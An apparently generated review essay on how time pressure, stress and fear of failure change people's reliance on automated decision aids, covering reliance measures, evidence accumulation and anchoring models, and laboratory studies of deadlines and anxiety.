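# Time pressure, stress and reliance on automated advice in dynamic decisions

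## What time pressure, dynamic decisions and reliance on automation mean

A decision aid is an automated system, AI or simpler, that gives a person a diagnosis or recommendation and leaves them free to accept or reject it. People use decision aids in defence, aviation, medicine and process control, often with little time to think. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had participants act as an operator assigning several uncrewed vehicles to missions. For each mission, a program recommended a vehicle, and the participant had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload.

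A hurried operator may become less accurate by accepting more wrong recommendations, rejecting more right ones, or both. The question is therefore whether time pressure makes people follow automated advice more, follow it less, or become worse at telling right advice from wrong, and how much of the effect comes through stress and fear of failure.

Time pressure matters wherever an organisation, such as a hospital or an air force, relies on a person to catch a machine's errors, because finding errors takes time. If hurried people accept whatever the machine proposes, they will miss its errors in the emergencies where catching them matters most. If they reject more of its advice, the organisation loses some of the benefit of a machine that is usually right. If they become worse at telling good advice from bad, the overall acceptance rate may not change, so a supervisor who watches only that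 rate could miss the problem.

### Time constraints and time pressure

A time constraint is a limit on the time available for a decision, whether or not the person feels hurried by it. Time pressure occurs when the time available is, or feels, shorter than the decision needs. We therefore need to know how long a task takes to judge whether a given limit is likely to create time pressure. For example, a twelve-second limit leaves plenty of time to read a gauge but far too little to read a contract.

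A later version of the vehicle task allows a rough comparison of time needed with time available. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave everyone 25 seconds. Correct decisions took 10.7 to 11.9 seconds on average when the aid gave advice, and about 14 seconds in practice trials without it. People using the aid therefore needed a little under half of the 25-second limit, and would need 90 to 100% of a 12-second limit. People working without the aid would need about 1.2 times the 12 seconds. On these figures, the 12-second limit leaves the average participant no time to solve the whole problem independently and then compare answers. The figures are only a guide, since people with 25 seconds have no reason to rush and the unaided trials came first, before anyone had much practice.

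Experimenters create time pressure in at least five ways, which do not all squeeze the same part of the decision:

- They show the material briefly and then remove it. This limits what people can take in, though they may think about it afterwards for as long as they like.
- They set a response deadline. *The moral decision making during human AI interaction* is an example: participants had 15 seconds or 4 to judge military scenarios, with and without AI advice, and the researchers expected the shorter deadline to produce more over-reliance.
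- They display a countdown clock, usually together with a deadline. The clock keeps the shortage in view and takes some glances away from the task.
- They fix a total time for a batch of cases. People can then hurry through easy cases and save time for hard ones, which a deadline on each case prevents.
- They tell people that time is short. This can change how hurried people feel without taking away a second.

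How a task scores late answers also affects the results. In the version that Tatasciore and colleagues ran, the program scored a missing answer as wrong. When the recommendation was wrong, running out of time therefore lowered the measured rate of correct rejections as much as accepting the bad advice did. This probably happened rarely with a 25-second limit, but under a tight deadline the same rule can make slow participants appear to trust the advice too much.

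Time pressure may also act as a stressor, which is a demand that a person judges may exceed their ability to cope and that produces a bodily or emotional response. One such response is fear of failure, or anxiety about performing badly or being wrong and about the consequences. The students in the 2024 vehicle experiment could earn a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars. An officer who sends the wrong vehicle on a real mission has much more to fear, even if the ratio of time needed to time available is the same.

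### Decisions in a situation that keeps moving

Someone who chooses between a certain 50 dollars and a coin toss for 100 faces a one-off choice. The options stay put while the person thinks, and the next choice starts afresh. Much of what people do at work is different. The psychologist Ward Edwards described the other kind of problem, dynamic decision-making, in 1962. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* credits Edwards with three defining characteristics and later researchers with the addition of real time. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer gave a list of four in an invited paper in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992):

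1. Reaching the goal takes a series of decisions.
2. The decisions depend on one another: earlier ones limit what is possible later.
3. The situation changes by itself and also because of what the decision-maker does.
4. The decisions happen in real time, so a correct decision at the wrong moment can still fail.

Brehmer's example is a fire chief who gets reports from a spotter plane and sends units to a forest fire. The fire grows while the chief thinks, and it goes on growing while the units travel. The chief therefore has to send enough units for the fire that will be burning when they arrive, which is bigger than the one in the report. Some invented numbers show the cost of delay. Suppose the fire covers 10 hectares, grows by 2 hectares a minute, and lies 15 minutes from the station. A chief who decides at once needs enough units for 40 hectares. One who spends five minutes on the decision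 needs enough for 50. If the station has units for only 45, the five minutes have lost the forest. (Brehmer drew the growth of the burning area as a straight line. A front that advances at a steady speed in all directions covers ground faster than that, so real delay can cost more.)

Waiting is therefore also a choice. It can be the right one, because another report may show that the fire is heading for a lake. The problem is hard because more land burns while the chief waits for information.

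Brehmer called dynamic tasks inherently stressful because people cannot always control when or how often they must make a decision. But Brehmer also noted that a factory operator may run a process below its best level because the best level would require too many interventions. People can therefore partly manage the time pressure in a dynamic task, unlike a deadline set by an experimenter.

An experiment may have only some of the four characteristics. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a naval task in which participants had to find out which of six ships was hunting or shadowing their own. They moved their ship one step at a time, watched how the others responded, and decided after each step whether to name a suspect or gather more evidence. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect. Evidence built up over linked decisions, as Edwards's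 definition requires. But the other ships moved only when the participant moved, so participants could think for a minute without the situation changing. The vehicle task has a deadline on every mission, but the outcome of one mission does not affect the next, so strictly it is a long series of separate decisions made under time pressure.

Patton and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, from 1987, that had tested automated help in a dynamic decision task. They defined "dynamic decision" narrowly, based on the gradual accumulation of evidence, and acknowledged that there are many realistic simulations of people working with automation.

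### Reliance, over-reliance and automation bias

Reliance means letting the aid's output determine one's decision. It includes both acting on an alarm and doing nothing because no alarm has sounded, although some researchers use separate words for the two. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. This can easily happen when time is short.

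Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Earlier automation researchers called these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. At the extreme, Patton and colleagues write, a person ignores the raw data. Many authors use the term as a synonym for over-reliance, but it helps to separate the process from the outcome. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the scan shows automation bias, but has over-relied only if the diagnosis is wrong. Over-reliance can also occur without the bias, for example when a doctor studies the scan for ten minutes and then accepts a wrong diagnosis. Time pressure could plausibly produce a lot of automation bias that would not show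 in the results until the aid made a mistake.

Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time and a hurried operator, working alone, is right 60% of the time. If the operator has no time to tell good advice from bad, always accepting the advice is the best policy available, although it counts as over-reliance in the 25% of cases where the aid is wrong. Raees and Papangelis do not regard such blanket acceptance as appropriate, since the person is merely complying. The operator does contribute nothing, but accepting the advice is not necessarily a mistake. When a study finds more over-reliance under time pressure, the operators may be responding sensibly to having no time.

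### How researchers measure reliance

Most measures depend on what the person would have decided without the aid, so researchers often ask for an initial answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a sequence. It makes measurement easier but the task less realistic, because it gives people time to think before the advice arrives. In the vehicle task, as in many real control rooms, the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

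Where the answer is a quantity, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A person who first estimates 40, sees the advice 60 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 would give a weight of 0, and moving to 60 a weight of 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it does not reflect whether the advice was good.

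One invented example illustrates all the other measures for choices between two answers. A person judges 100 cases, first alone and then with advice from an aid. The aid is right on 75 cases, and the person's initial answer is right on 70. The aid and the person initially agree on 65 cases, and they are right on 55 of those and wrong on 10. On 20 cases the aid is right and the person is wrong, and the person switches to the aid's answer on 12 of them. On the remaining 15 the aid is wrong and the person is right, and the person switches on 6. The person always keeps an answer that the aid agrees with.

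The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the aid's, here 65 + 12 + 6, or 83%. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changes an initial answer after seeing the advice, here 12 + 6, or 18%. Some researchers divide by only the cases of initial disagreement, here 35, which gives 51% for the same behaviour, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing papers.

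Accuracy on the cases where the aid errs is a closer measure of how well a person catches a machine's mistakes. The person ends up right on 9 of these 25 cases, or 36%. Even this figure needs careful interpretation, because the person had already made 10 of the 16 errors before seeing any advice.

Sensitivity comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from any leaning towards one answer. Its usual measure, d′, compares the rate of accepting right advice with the rate of accepting wrong advice:

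$$d' = z(\text{right advice accepted}) - z(\text{wrong advice accepted})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. The person in the example accepts right advice on 67 of 75 cases and wrong advice on 16 of 25, so d′ is 1.24 − 0.36, or about 0.89. A d′ of zero would mean accepting wrong advice as readily as right advice. Another measure, c, measures the person's overall tendency to agree or disagree with the advice, and negative values mean a tendency to agree.

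The last two measures use only the cases of initial disagreement, because when person and aid start with the same answer nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid at all. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the formulas, which they took from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person starts wrong and the aid is right}}$$

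$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person starts right and the aid is wrong}}$$

In the example these are 12/20 and 9/15, both 0.6. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

An experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows why the two measures of reliance are needed together. They asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using one aid trained on balanced data and another trained mostly on dengue cases. Both aids gave wrong advice on half the patients shown. Relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 with the balanced aid and 0.12 with the other, while relative self-reliance averaged 0.58 and 0.75. With the aid trained mostly on dengue cases, people were better at resisting bad advice but rarely accepted good advice, perhaps because they had noticed the run of dengue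 diagnoses. A score for resisting bad advice alone would have shown the improvement but missed the drop in accepting good advice.

The same caution applies to agreement, the easiest measure to collect. Suppose hurry raises the agreement rate in the invented example from 83% to 88%, with the same initial answers. The five extra switches could all be towards right advice, or all towards wrong advice:

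| | No hurry | Hurry, extra switches to right advice | Hurry, extra switches to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Switch rate | 18% | 23% | 23% |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 81% | 71% |
| Accuracy where the aid errs | 36% | 36% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.89 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

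A rise in agreement does not by itself show a rise in over-reliance. When Tatasciore and colleagues added a display of how the aid had reached its recommendation, the 64 students who saw no confidence rating accepted right advice more often (91% of the time against 85%) but rejected wrong advice at almost the same rate (73% against 72%). Since the aid was right on three missions in four, these rates imply that overall agreement rose from about 71% to 75%. The value of c also fell, from −0.23 to −0.40, which on its own would suggest that the students had become more compliant.

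Switching can be misread in a similar way. Time pressure can also make people's initial answers less accurate, so an aid that is usually right has more mistakes to correct. The switch rate can then rise even though nobody has become more willing to follow advice.

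## Theories of how a shortage of time changes the use of advice

Time pressure can change how people use advice in other ways besides making their initial answers worse. Psychologists have several theories of how a shortage of time affects decisions. They developed most of these theories for people deciding alone, so applying them to decision aids takes an extra step, and the theories do not all predict the same effect.

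### Switching to a simpler rule

A thorough way to choose among several options is to score each one on every attribute, multiply each score by the attribute's importance, and take the option with the highest total. A rougher way, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff, and moves on to the next attribute until one option remains. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, compared ten such decision rules. They counted the elementary mental steps each rule needs, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and then ran the rules on a computer with a limit on the number of steps allowed.

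The thorough rule took 28 steps on average with two options and two attributes, and 400 with eight of each. It did badly when Payne and colleagues stopped every rule after 50 steps. On a scale where 0 is a random choice and 1 is the thorough rule's choice with unlimited steps, its score fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one type of problem. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. Someone who adds up scores option by option may run out of time knowing a lot about two options and nothing about the other six, which is less useful than a quick look at one attribute of every option.

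Payne and colleagues then observed people choosing under time pressure. Sixteen students chose among sets of four gambles, with the payoffs and probabilities hidden behind boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was inside it, so the computer recorded what each student looked at and for how long. With a 15-second limit, students opened 16.7 boxes per choice instead of 35.0, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome (40% against 37%). They also moved a little more often from one gamble to the next on the same outcome, as someone using elimination by aspects would. Another ten students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up, but they showed only weak signs of concentrating on the most important information and no sign of switching to a new rule.

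Payne and colleagues suggested from the two experiments that people respond to time pressure in a fixed order. They speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change to a simpler rule only when the pressure is severe. The evidence for this order is modest, because it comes from comparing two small groups, and the change in how students moved between boxes just missed the usual standard of significance. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) describes earlier research in which the people who sped up most tended to filter information least, which looks more like a choice between two methods than a sequence. It also says that some people ignore the deadline and others fall back on habit.

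Following a decision aid takes about as little effort as any rule can, since the operator only has to read one recommendation and act on it. A competent aid has also taken every option into account, which is the property that helped the simple rules in the simulations. This account therefore predicts that under mild time pressure people will check less of the raw data but make mostly the same decisions, and that under severe pressure they will shift abruptly towards accepting whatever the aid recommends. The shift depends on the aid's reputation, because an operator who distrusts the aid could simplify just as well by looking at one familiar gauge and ignoring the advice.

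Practice should matter too. Students with 15 seconds made worse choices than students with unlimited time, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session. By the second half, the students with 15 seconds had apparently found rules that suited the limit. Other situations, such as Brehmer's forest fire, have no deadline, but every second of thought makes the outcome worse. *When time is money* reports that people mostly adapted to this kind of pressure, but that they earned less when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort. An operator whose superiors insist on accuracy might likewise spend too long checking a good recommendation.

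### Stopping with less evidence

Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as the gradual collection of noisy evidence until one answer has enough. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) apply these models to accepting or rejecting advice, using three main quantities. The rate is how fast evidence builds up for an answer, the threshold is how much evidence a person needs before responding, and the starting point reflects any preference the person has before looking at the evidence. Someone inclined to agree with the aid starts nearer the threshold for accepting.

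On the classical explanation, people under a deadline lower their thresholds. They answer sooner, and chance fluctuations in the evidence decide more of their answers. (Fear of being wrong could work in the opposite direction, since people who want to avoid mistakes tend to raise their thresholds.)

Advice could affect this process in two ways. If the aid is usually right, a person may start closer to accepting its answer before examining anything. Or the advice may change how fast evidence accumulates. Luke Strickland and colleagues proposed two versions of this second effect, which *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains. In excitation, the advice speeds up the accumulation of evidence for the aid's answer, and in inhibition it slows down the accumulation of evidence against it.

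It matters a great deal which of these happens, as the simplest model, the diffusion model, makes clear. In it, a single running total moves up or down. The person rejects the advice if the total reaches 0 and accepts if it reaches *a*. If the total starts at *z*, drifts at an average rate *v* and has noise of variance σ² per unit of time, then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2vz/\sigma^2}}{1 - e^{-2va/\sigma^2}}$$

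Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, simulated time pressure by reducing *a* from 2 to 1, and gave some of their simulated people a head start of 0.25 towards one answer. The table uses those values, and the rest are invented: σ² is 1, and *v* is 0.5 when the advice is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. In the last row, the advice adds 0.25 to the drift. The aid is right 75% of the time.

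| What the advice changes | Right advice accepted, unhurried → hurried | Wrong advice accepted, unhurried → hurried | All advice accepted, unhurried → hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% → 62% | 27% → 38% | 62% → 56% |
| Starting point | 83% → 83% | 39% → 65% | 72% → 79% |
| Rate | 82% → 68% | 38% → 44% | 71% → 62% |

Time pressure increases over-reliance in every row, because lower thresholds make people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Sensitivity (d′) roughly halves in all three, from about 1.2 to about 0.6. But people accept more advice overall only if the advice moves the starting point, because a shift of fixed size covers more of the distance when the thresholds are close together. A change in rate takes time to have an effect, so a deadline weakens it, and people then reject more right advice and accept more wrong advice.

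Chen and Krajbich found the starting-point pattern in a task without advice. They asked 102 people to make 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, some within two seconds and some only after a ten-second wait. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous, while selfish people became more selfish. If people had begun each choice without leaning towards either option, time pressure should have moved both groups towards choosing each option half the time.

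The evidence on advice is less clear. Van Maanen and colleagues had two groups of 46 people look at X-rays and agree or disagree with a stated diagnosis, which was right on about 60 to 65% of images. They concluded that people leaned towards agreeing before they saw the image, and needed slightly more evidence to decide when the advice supposedly came from an AI than when it came from people. The initial lean was 5 to 30 times as large as the extra caution about AI. These estimates are hard to take entirely at face value, because nobody can know whether a diagnosis is right before looking at the X-ray, so a true initial lean should be the same for right and wrong advice. In the fitted models, it appeared mainly for wrong advice. With right AI advice in the second experiment, agreeing took more evidence than disagreeing (4.4 units against 3.0). Some of the effect attributed to the starting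 point may therefore arise later, while people are looking at the image. One experiment comparing AI and human advisers under time pressure also placed the effect of advice mainly in the starting point.

Strickland's work suggests that advice instead changes the rate at which evidence accumulates. Strickland, Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, had people judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close together, with aids of varying reliability. When the aid was less reliable, participants mostly treated it as an adviser. When it was highly reliable, its recommendation added evidence directly to the decision, more so among people who said they trusted it. According to the guide, this direct effect appears mainly when the aid is better at the task than the person, while an equal or worse aid mainly causes inhibition. Advice may also affect both the starting point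 and the rate. An aid's recommendation is much like a cue that one response is 70% likely, and Puri, Hinder and Heathcote (2023), in *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?*, note that researchers usually assume such a cue affects only the evidence people require, but that it may affect the rate too.

The assumption that deadlines affect only the threshold is also in doubt. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* lists several studies in which pressure to be fast also changed the rate, and sometimes the time people spent on perceiving and responding. People also don't seem to manage their thresholds ideally. Someone facing a firm deadline should accept less and less evidence as it approaches, because even a guess is better than a missed answer. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under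 response deadlines*, gave ten people 0.8 or 1 second to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and found little sign of this. They suspected that such decisions end too quickly for people to adjust partway through. An operator with 12 seconds and several displays has more time to adjust, so results from one-second tasks may not apply to control rooms.

### Adjusting from the advice and stopping early

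People asked to estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just seen, called an anchor, and adjust away from it. They tend to end up too close to the anchor, even when it is arbitrary. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI recommendation also works as an anchor. Adjusting takes effort and time, so a hurried person stops sooner and stays closer to the advice.

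Suppose someone who would have estimated 40 alone first sees advice of 60. With plenty of time, they would settle on 44, giving the advice a weight of 0.2. They start at 60 and adjust by 2 units a second, so reaching 44 takes eight seconds. If they have only three seconds, they stop at 54, and the weight of advice rises to 0.7. Most of this increase comes from the shortage of time, since their opinion of the aid has not improved.

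The prediction reverses if the same person writes down 40 before seeing the advice, because 40 is then the anchor. With one second left after reading the advice, they get only to 42, and the weight of advice is 0.1. Anchoring therefore predicts that time pressure increases reliance when the advice comes first and reduces it when people form their own answer first. Swaroop and colleagues expected time pressure to increase over-reliance when the advice came first, but not necessarily when people answered first.

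Anchoring on advice may not be a bias. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that many anchors are sensible starting points. Someone valuing a four-bedroom house can reasonably start with the price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room. Collins also cites a 2015 argument by Griffiths and colleagues that stopping early can be the best policy once the time and effort of further thinking are taken into account. Unlike an arbitrary number, a good aid's output should strongly influence an estimate, so an estimate close to the advice is weak evidence of bias unless the researcher also knows how accurate the aid is. The anchoring account fits a choice between two answers less well, because there is no intermediate answer to stop at. In that case, anchoring amounts to much the same thing as a starting point nearer to the aid's answer,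 and a deadline should have the effects in the second row of the table.

### Keeping the first answer

Advice is often harder to use than these theories assume. A person has to find the recommendation, read it, perhaps read the reasons for it, and compare it with what they already believe. If they have an answer before they do any of that, the quickest course is to act on their own answer.

Experienced people often have an answer early. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on experts in real settings, including firefighters, ship commanders and pilots. Under time pressure, these experts recognise a familiar pattern and retrieve a course of action from memory, and they rarely compare a long list of options. Strong chess players often play the first move that comes to mind. On this account, experts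 may ignore automated advice even when they trust it, because they may decide before they consider it.

In a hypothetical case, an expert needs four seconds to recognise a situation, three to read the aid's recommendation and five to check it against the data. With a limit of 12 seconds, the expert can do all three. With eight, the expert can read the advice but not check it, and must either follow it or dismiss it on general grounds. With five, the expert acts alone. As the limit tightens from 12 seconds to five, reliance could therefore rise at first and then fall sharply. Two experiments with different limits could find opposite effects in the same people.

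This account predicts that people under time pressure will switch to the advice less often, whether it is right or wrong, so over-reliance falls and under-reliance rises. The effect should be largest for experts, for advice that arrives late, and for advice with long explanations. It should be small for novices, who have no quick answer of their own, and for an aid that simply highlights one option from the start. Swaroop and colleagues mention a related risk that, even without a deadline, experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to a later recommendation.

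People who take in the advice first need extra time to disagree with it. In the aircraft task, Strickland and colleagues found that people who correctly overruled wrong advice took longer than they did on matched cases without an aid. A deadline would then prevent some of the overruling, and people would follow wrong advice more often. For any particular system, it is therefore useful to ask whether the person has the aid's answer or their own in mind when time runs out.

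In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) drew on published research and two expert workshops to write guidelines for teams of people and machines. They expect limited time for deliberation to raise the risk of both uncritical acceptance and uncritical rejection of a machine's support. They also note that deadlines may lead people to require less evidence and that stress can make people stick more to their initial choices. The review did not test how often either error happens, but the two are compatible, because a hurried operator could accept more wrong advice when the aid's recommendation appears first and reject more right advice when it arrives late. The rate version of the accumulation model produces both errors even within one task.

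### When more reliance is the right response

None of these accounts settles how much a hurried person ought to rely on an aid. Some simple probability helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. A person gets it right with probability *h* and an aid with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The aid is right and the person wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*). Given a disagreement, then,

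$$P(\text{aid is right}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

Now suppose hurry lowers the person's own accuracy from 85% to 70%:

| Aid's accuracy | Chance that the aid is right in a disagreement, person 85% accurate | Same, person 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Time pressure raises the chance that the aid is right in every row, although the aid has not improved. The person should follow the advice only if that chance exceeds one half, which happens exactly when the aid is more accurate than the person. With the 90% aid, the person should follow the advice with or without time pressure, but ignoring it is a worse mistake under pressure. With the 80% aid, the person should overrule the advice when unhurried but follow it when hurried. With the 60% aid, the person should overrule the advice even when hurried.

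Time pressure can plausibly reduce people's accuracy enough to change whether they should follow advice. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* describes an experiment in which 21 people judged the direction of moving dots. A deadline of 1.4 seconds, with a heavy penalty for missing it, cut their accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. If they had worked with an independent aid that was right 80% of the time, the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement would have risen from 38% to 53%, so they would have done slightly better to start following it.

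Relying more on the aid under time pressure can therefore be right, but following it in every disagreement is a crude policy, because *h* is an average and even a hurried person finds some cases easy. Someone who is justifiably 99% sure of an answer should keep it when the 90%-accurate aid disagrees, because the aid then has only an 8% chance of being right. The aid's confidence can also vary. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compares ways people might combine their own judgement with an aid's, and reports that people did about equally well whether the aid gave a graded judgement or a plain yes or no.

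The calculation also leaves out errors that the person and the aid share, for instance because both depend on the same faulty sensor. If the 90% accurate aid and the 70% accurate person make independent errors, both are wrong in 3% of cases. If shared errors raise that figure to 8%, the aid is more likely to be right when the two disagree (92% rather than 79%), but the two are less likely to be right when they agree (89% rather than 95%). A hurried operator who takes agreement as confirmation will therefore be too confident.

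The formula also ignores the harm that delay can do while a person checks the advice. If the hurried person follows the 90%-accurate aid in every disagreement, about 21 in 100 of those decisions will be wrong. A check that always revealed the right answer would be worth making as long as the delay did less than 21% as much harm as a wrong decision. For a fire chief watching a fire spread, that might justify a one-minute check but not a ten-minute one.

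The largest omission is probably that people seldom know either *a* or *h*. A person whose accuracy has dropped from 85% to 70% may not notice, and will then keep overruling an 80% accurate aid that they should follow. The aid's accuracy can also change, perhaps from 90% in ordinary conditions to 60% in the unusual cases that make up many emergencies. A hurried person who is still right 70% of the time should then overrule it.

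## Laboratory studies of stress, deadlines and fear of failure

The theories above mostly treat hurried people as having less time to think, but hurried people may also be frightened. On one plausible account, a shortage of time causes stress, stress causes fear of failure, and a person who fears failure then relies on automated advice. But a deadline may not upset anyone, people may be tense without fearing failure, and those who do fear failure may check the advice more carefully instead of accepting it.

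### Judging whether one can cope

According to appraisal theory, stress depends on how a person compares the demands of a situation with their ability to meet them. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes two states. In a challenge state, people find the situation demanding but believe they can cope. Their heart and blood vessels respond efficiently, and they want to engage with the task. In a threat state, people feel unable to meet the demands, their bodies respond less efficiently, and they want to withdraw. The experimenters tried to induce these states by giving people positive or negative social feedback.

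The emotional effect of a deadline therefore varies. Suppose operators have 12 seconds for a decision that takes a practised operator 8 seconds and a new one 14. The practised operator may enjoy the pace, while the new one faces a demand they cannot meet. The managers Maule and Summers surveyed described deadlines as both a challenge and a hindrance.

A decision aid also changes the comparison, because the 12-second limit is no longer a threat if the new operator can accept a recommendation in three seconds. People may then rely on the aid partly because doing so relieves the stress. A simple correlation between stress and reliance is therefore hard to interpret, since an operator may be calm because they have already left the decision to the machine.

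### Whether a deadline makes people anxious

Maule, Hockey and Bdzola (2000), in *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty*, asked people to choose between safe and risky actions in imagined everyday situations. Half had unlimited time and half had a deadline. The people with a deadline felt more anxious but also more energetic. According to Maule and Summers, the researchers attributed the anxiety to the extra demands of the deadline, and the energy to greater involvement and harder work. Maule and Summers also warn that the energy may not last, because long periods of hard work tire people.

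This is good evidence that a deadline can cause anxiety, because the two groups differed only in the time they had. It is weaker evidence about fear of failure, because the anxiety scale ran from tense to calm and someone choosing between imagined actions has little to fail at. Maule and Summers add that nobody had shown whether the change in mood affected how people decided.

Believing that time is short can do harm even when the limit stays the same. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid large wins but lost money overall, and two paid smaller wins but made money, which the students had to discover as they drew. The experimenters told them all to choose each card within two seconds. They told one group that this was usually enough time to learn and complete the task successfully,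 and the other that it usually was not.

The score was the number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad decks. It averaged 22.49 in the group told it had enough time and 9.14 in the other group, or about 61 good cards against 55. The difference lasted through all 100 cards and was associated with a single remark made before the task.

Fear of failure could explain this, since the discouraging message implied that students would fail. But students who expected to fail may also have stopped trying, or may have considered less information because they thought they had to hurry. DeDonno and Demaree did not measure anxiety, and they said the cause remained unknown. They also had no control group that was told nothing about the time, so the difference between the groups may have come as much from the reassurance as from the warning.

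The Montreal Imaging Stress Task, a computer test that researchers designed to cause stress inside a brain scanner, makes failure nearly certain. The program first measures how long a person takes to do mental arithmetic, then sets a time limit 10% shorter. It shortens the limit again after three right answers in a row and lengthens it after three wrong answers, so people get only about 20 to 45% right. A bar on the screen shows them doing much worse than average. Between rounds, an investigator tells them that most people get 80 to 90% right, that their results are usable only if they come close to this, and that everyone in the control room is watching.

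In three studies with 42 people, 41 of them men, this treatment raised the stress hormone cortisol, typically by 50 to 100%. The comparison task used equally difficult arithmetic but had no time limit, performance bar or criticism, and people got about 90% right. The studies therefore show that hurry, failure and criticism are stressful together, but not how much of the stress would remain if people had the same short time limit and nobody judged them.

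Feeling stressed also need not make people perform worse. Singh and Ramchurn (2023), in *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress*, gave 32 people six minutes to move numbered blocks around a spreadsheet. The participants reported that the time limit stressed them, yet they sped up from 10.2 seconds a block in the first phase to 8.0 in the last, when an experimenter was counting down the final seconds. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the phases always ran in the same order. (The automated agents in the title were rivals that moved their own blocks, so the experiment has no bearing on taking advice.)

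### Panic, haste and the fear of being wrong

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed in 1977 that stress affects decisions differently at different levels. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested their prediction that people process information most carefully under moderate stress. With too little stress, they have no reason to bother. With too much, and with the belief that time is running out, they may become hypervigilant, which in this theory means close to panic. They search frantically, jump between options and seize on whatever seems to promise a quick escape. (Police trainers use the same word for alertness to danger, which is nearly the opposite.)

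Stress can produce some of this behaviour without any deadline. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Those under stress more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and looked through them less systematically. Being able to control the source of the stress made no difference.

However, a hurried search can sometimes work well. In an experiment with a more realistic task, people who used a hypervigilant strategy did better than people who used a careful one, presumably because the careful method took too long. *Decision making under stress* (2015) reports that people under emotional stress limited their search for information, but leaves open whether this helped or hurt them. In the simulations by Payne and colleagues, quick rules often beat thorough ones when few steps were available.

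The theory predicts that a hypervigilant person will choose prematurely, but not whether they will follow a decision aid. Hypervigilance could increase reliance on the aid if its recommendation is the first apparent solution. But a panicking person might equally rely on a familiar gauge or fail to take in the recommendation.

Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund made a more useful distinction, between wanting an answer quickly and being afraid of a wrong one. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, used the word "freezing" for the point at which someone stops considering other explanations and evidence that does not fit. They expected time pressure to increase freezing, and expected fear of being judged and found wrong to reduce it. In three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, they looked at three signs of freezing:

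- giving too much weight to the first information about a person;
- judging someone by an ethnic stereotype;
- staying too close to an anchor when estimating a quantity.

They also expected time pressure to matter more when people feared evaluation. This makes sense if people with nothing at stake stop thinking early anyway, because a deadline would then mainly affect those who would otherwise have kept checking.

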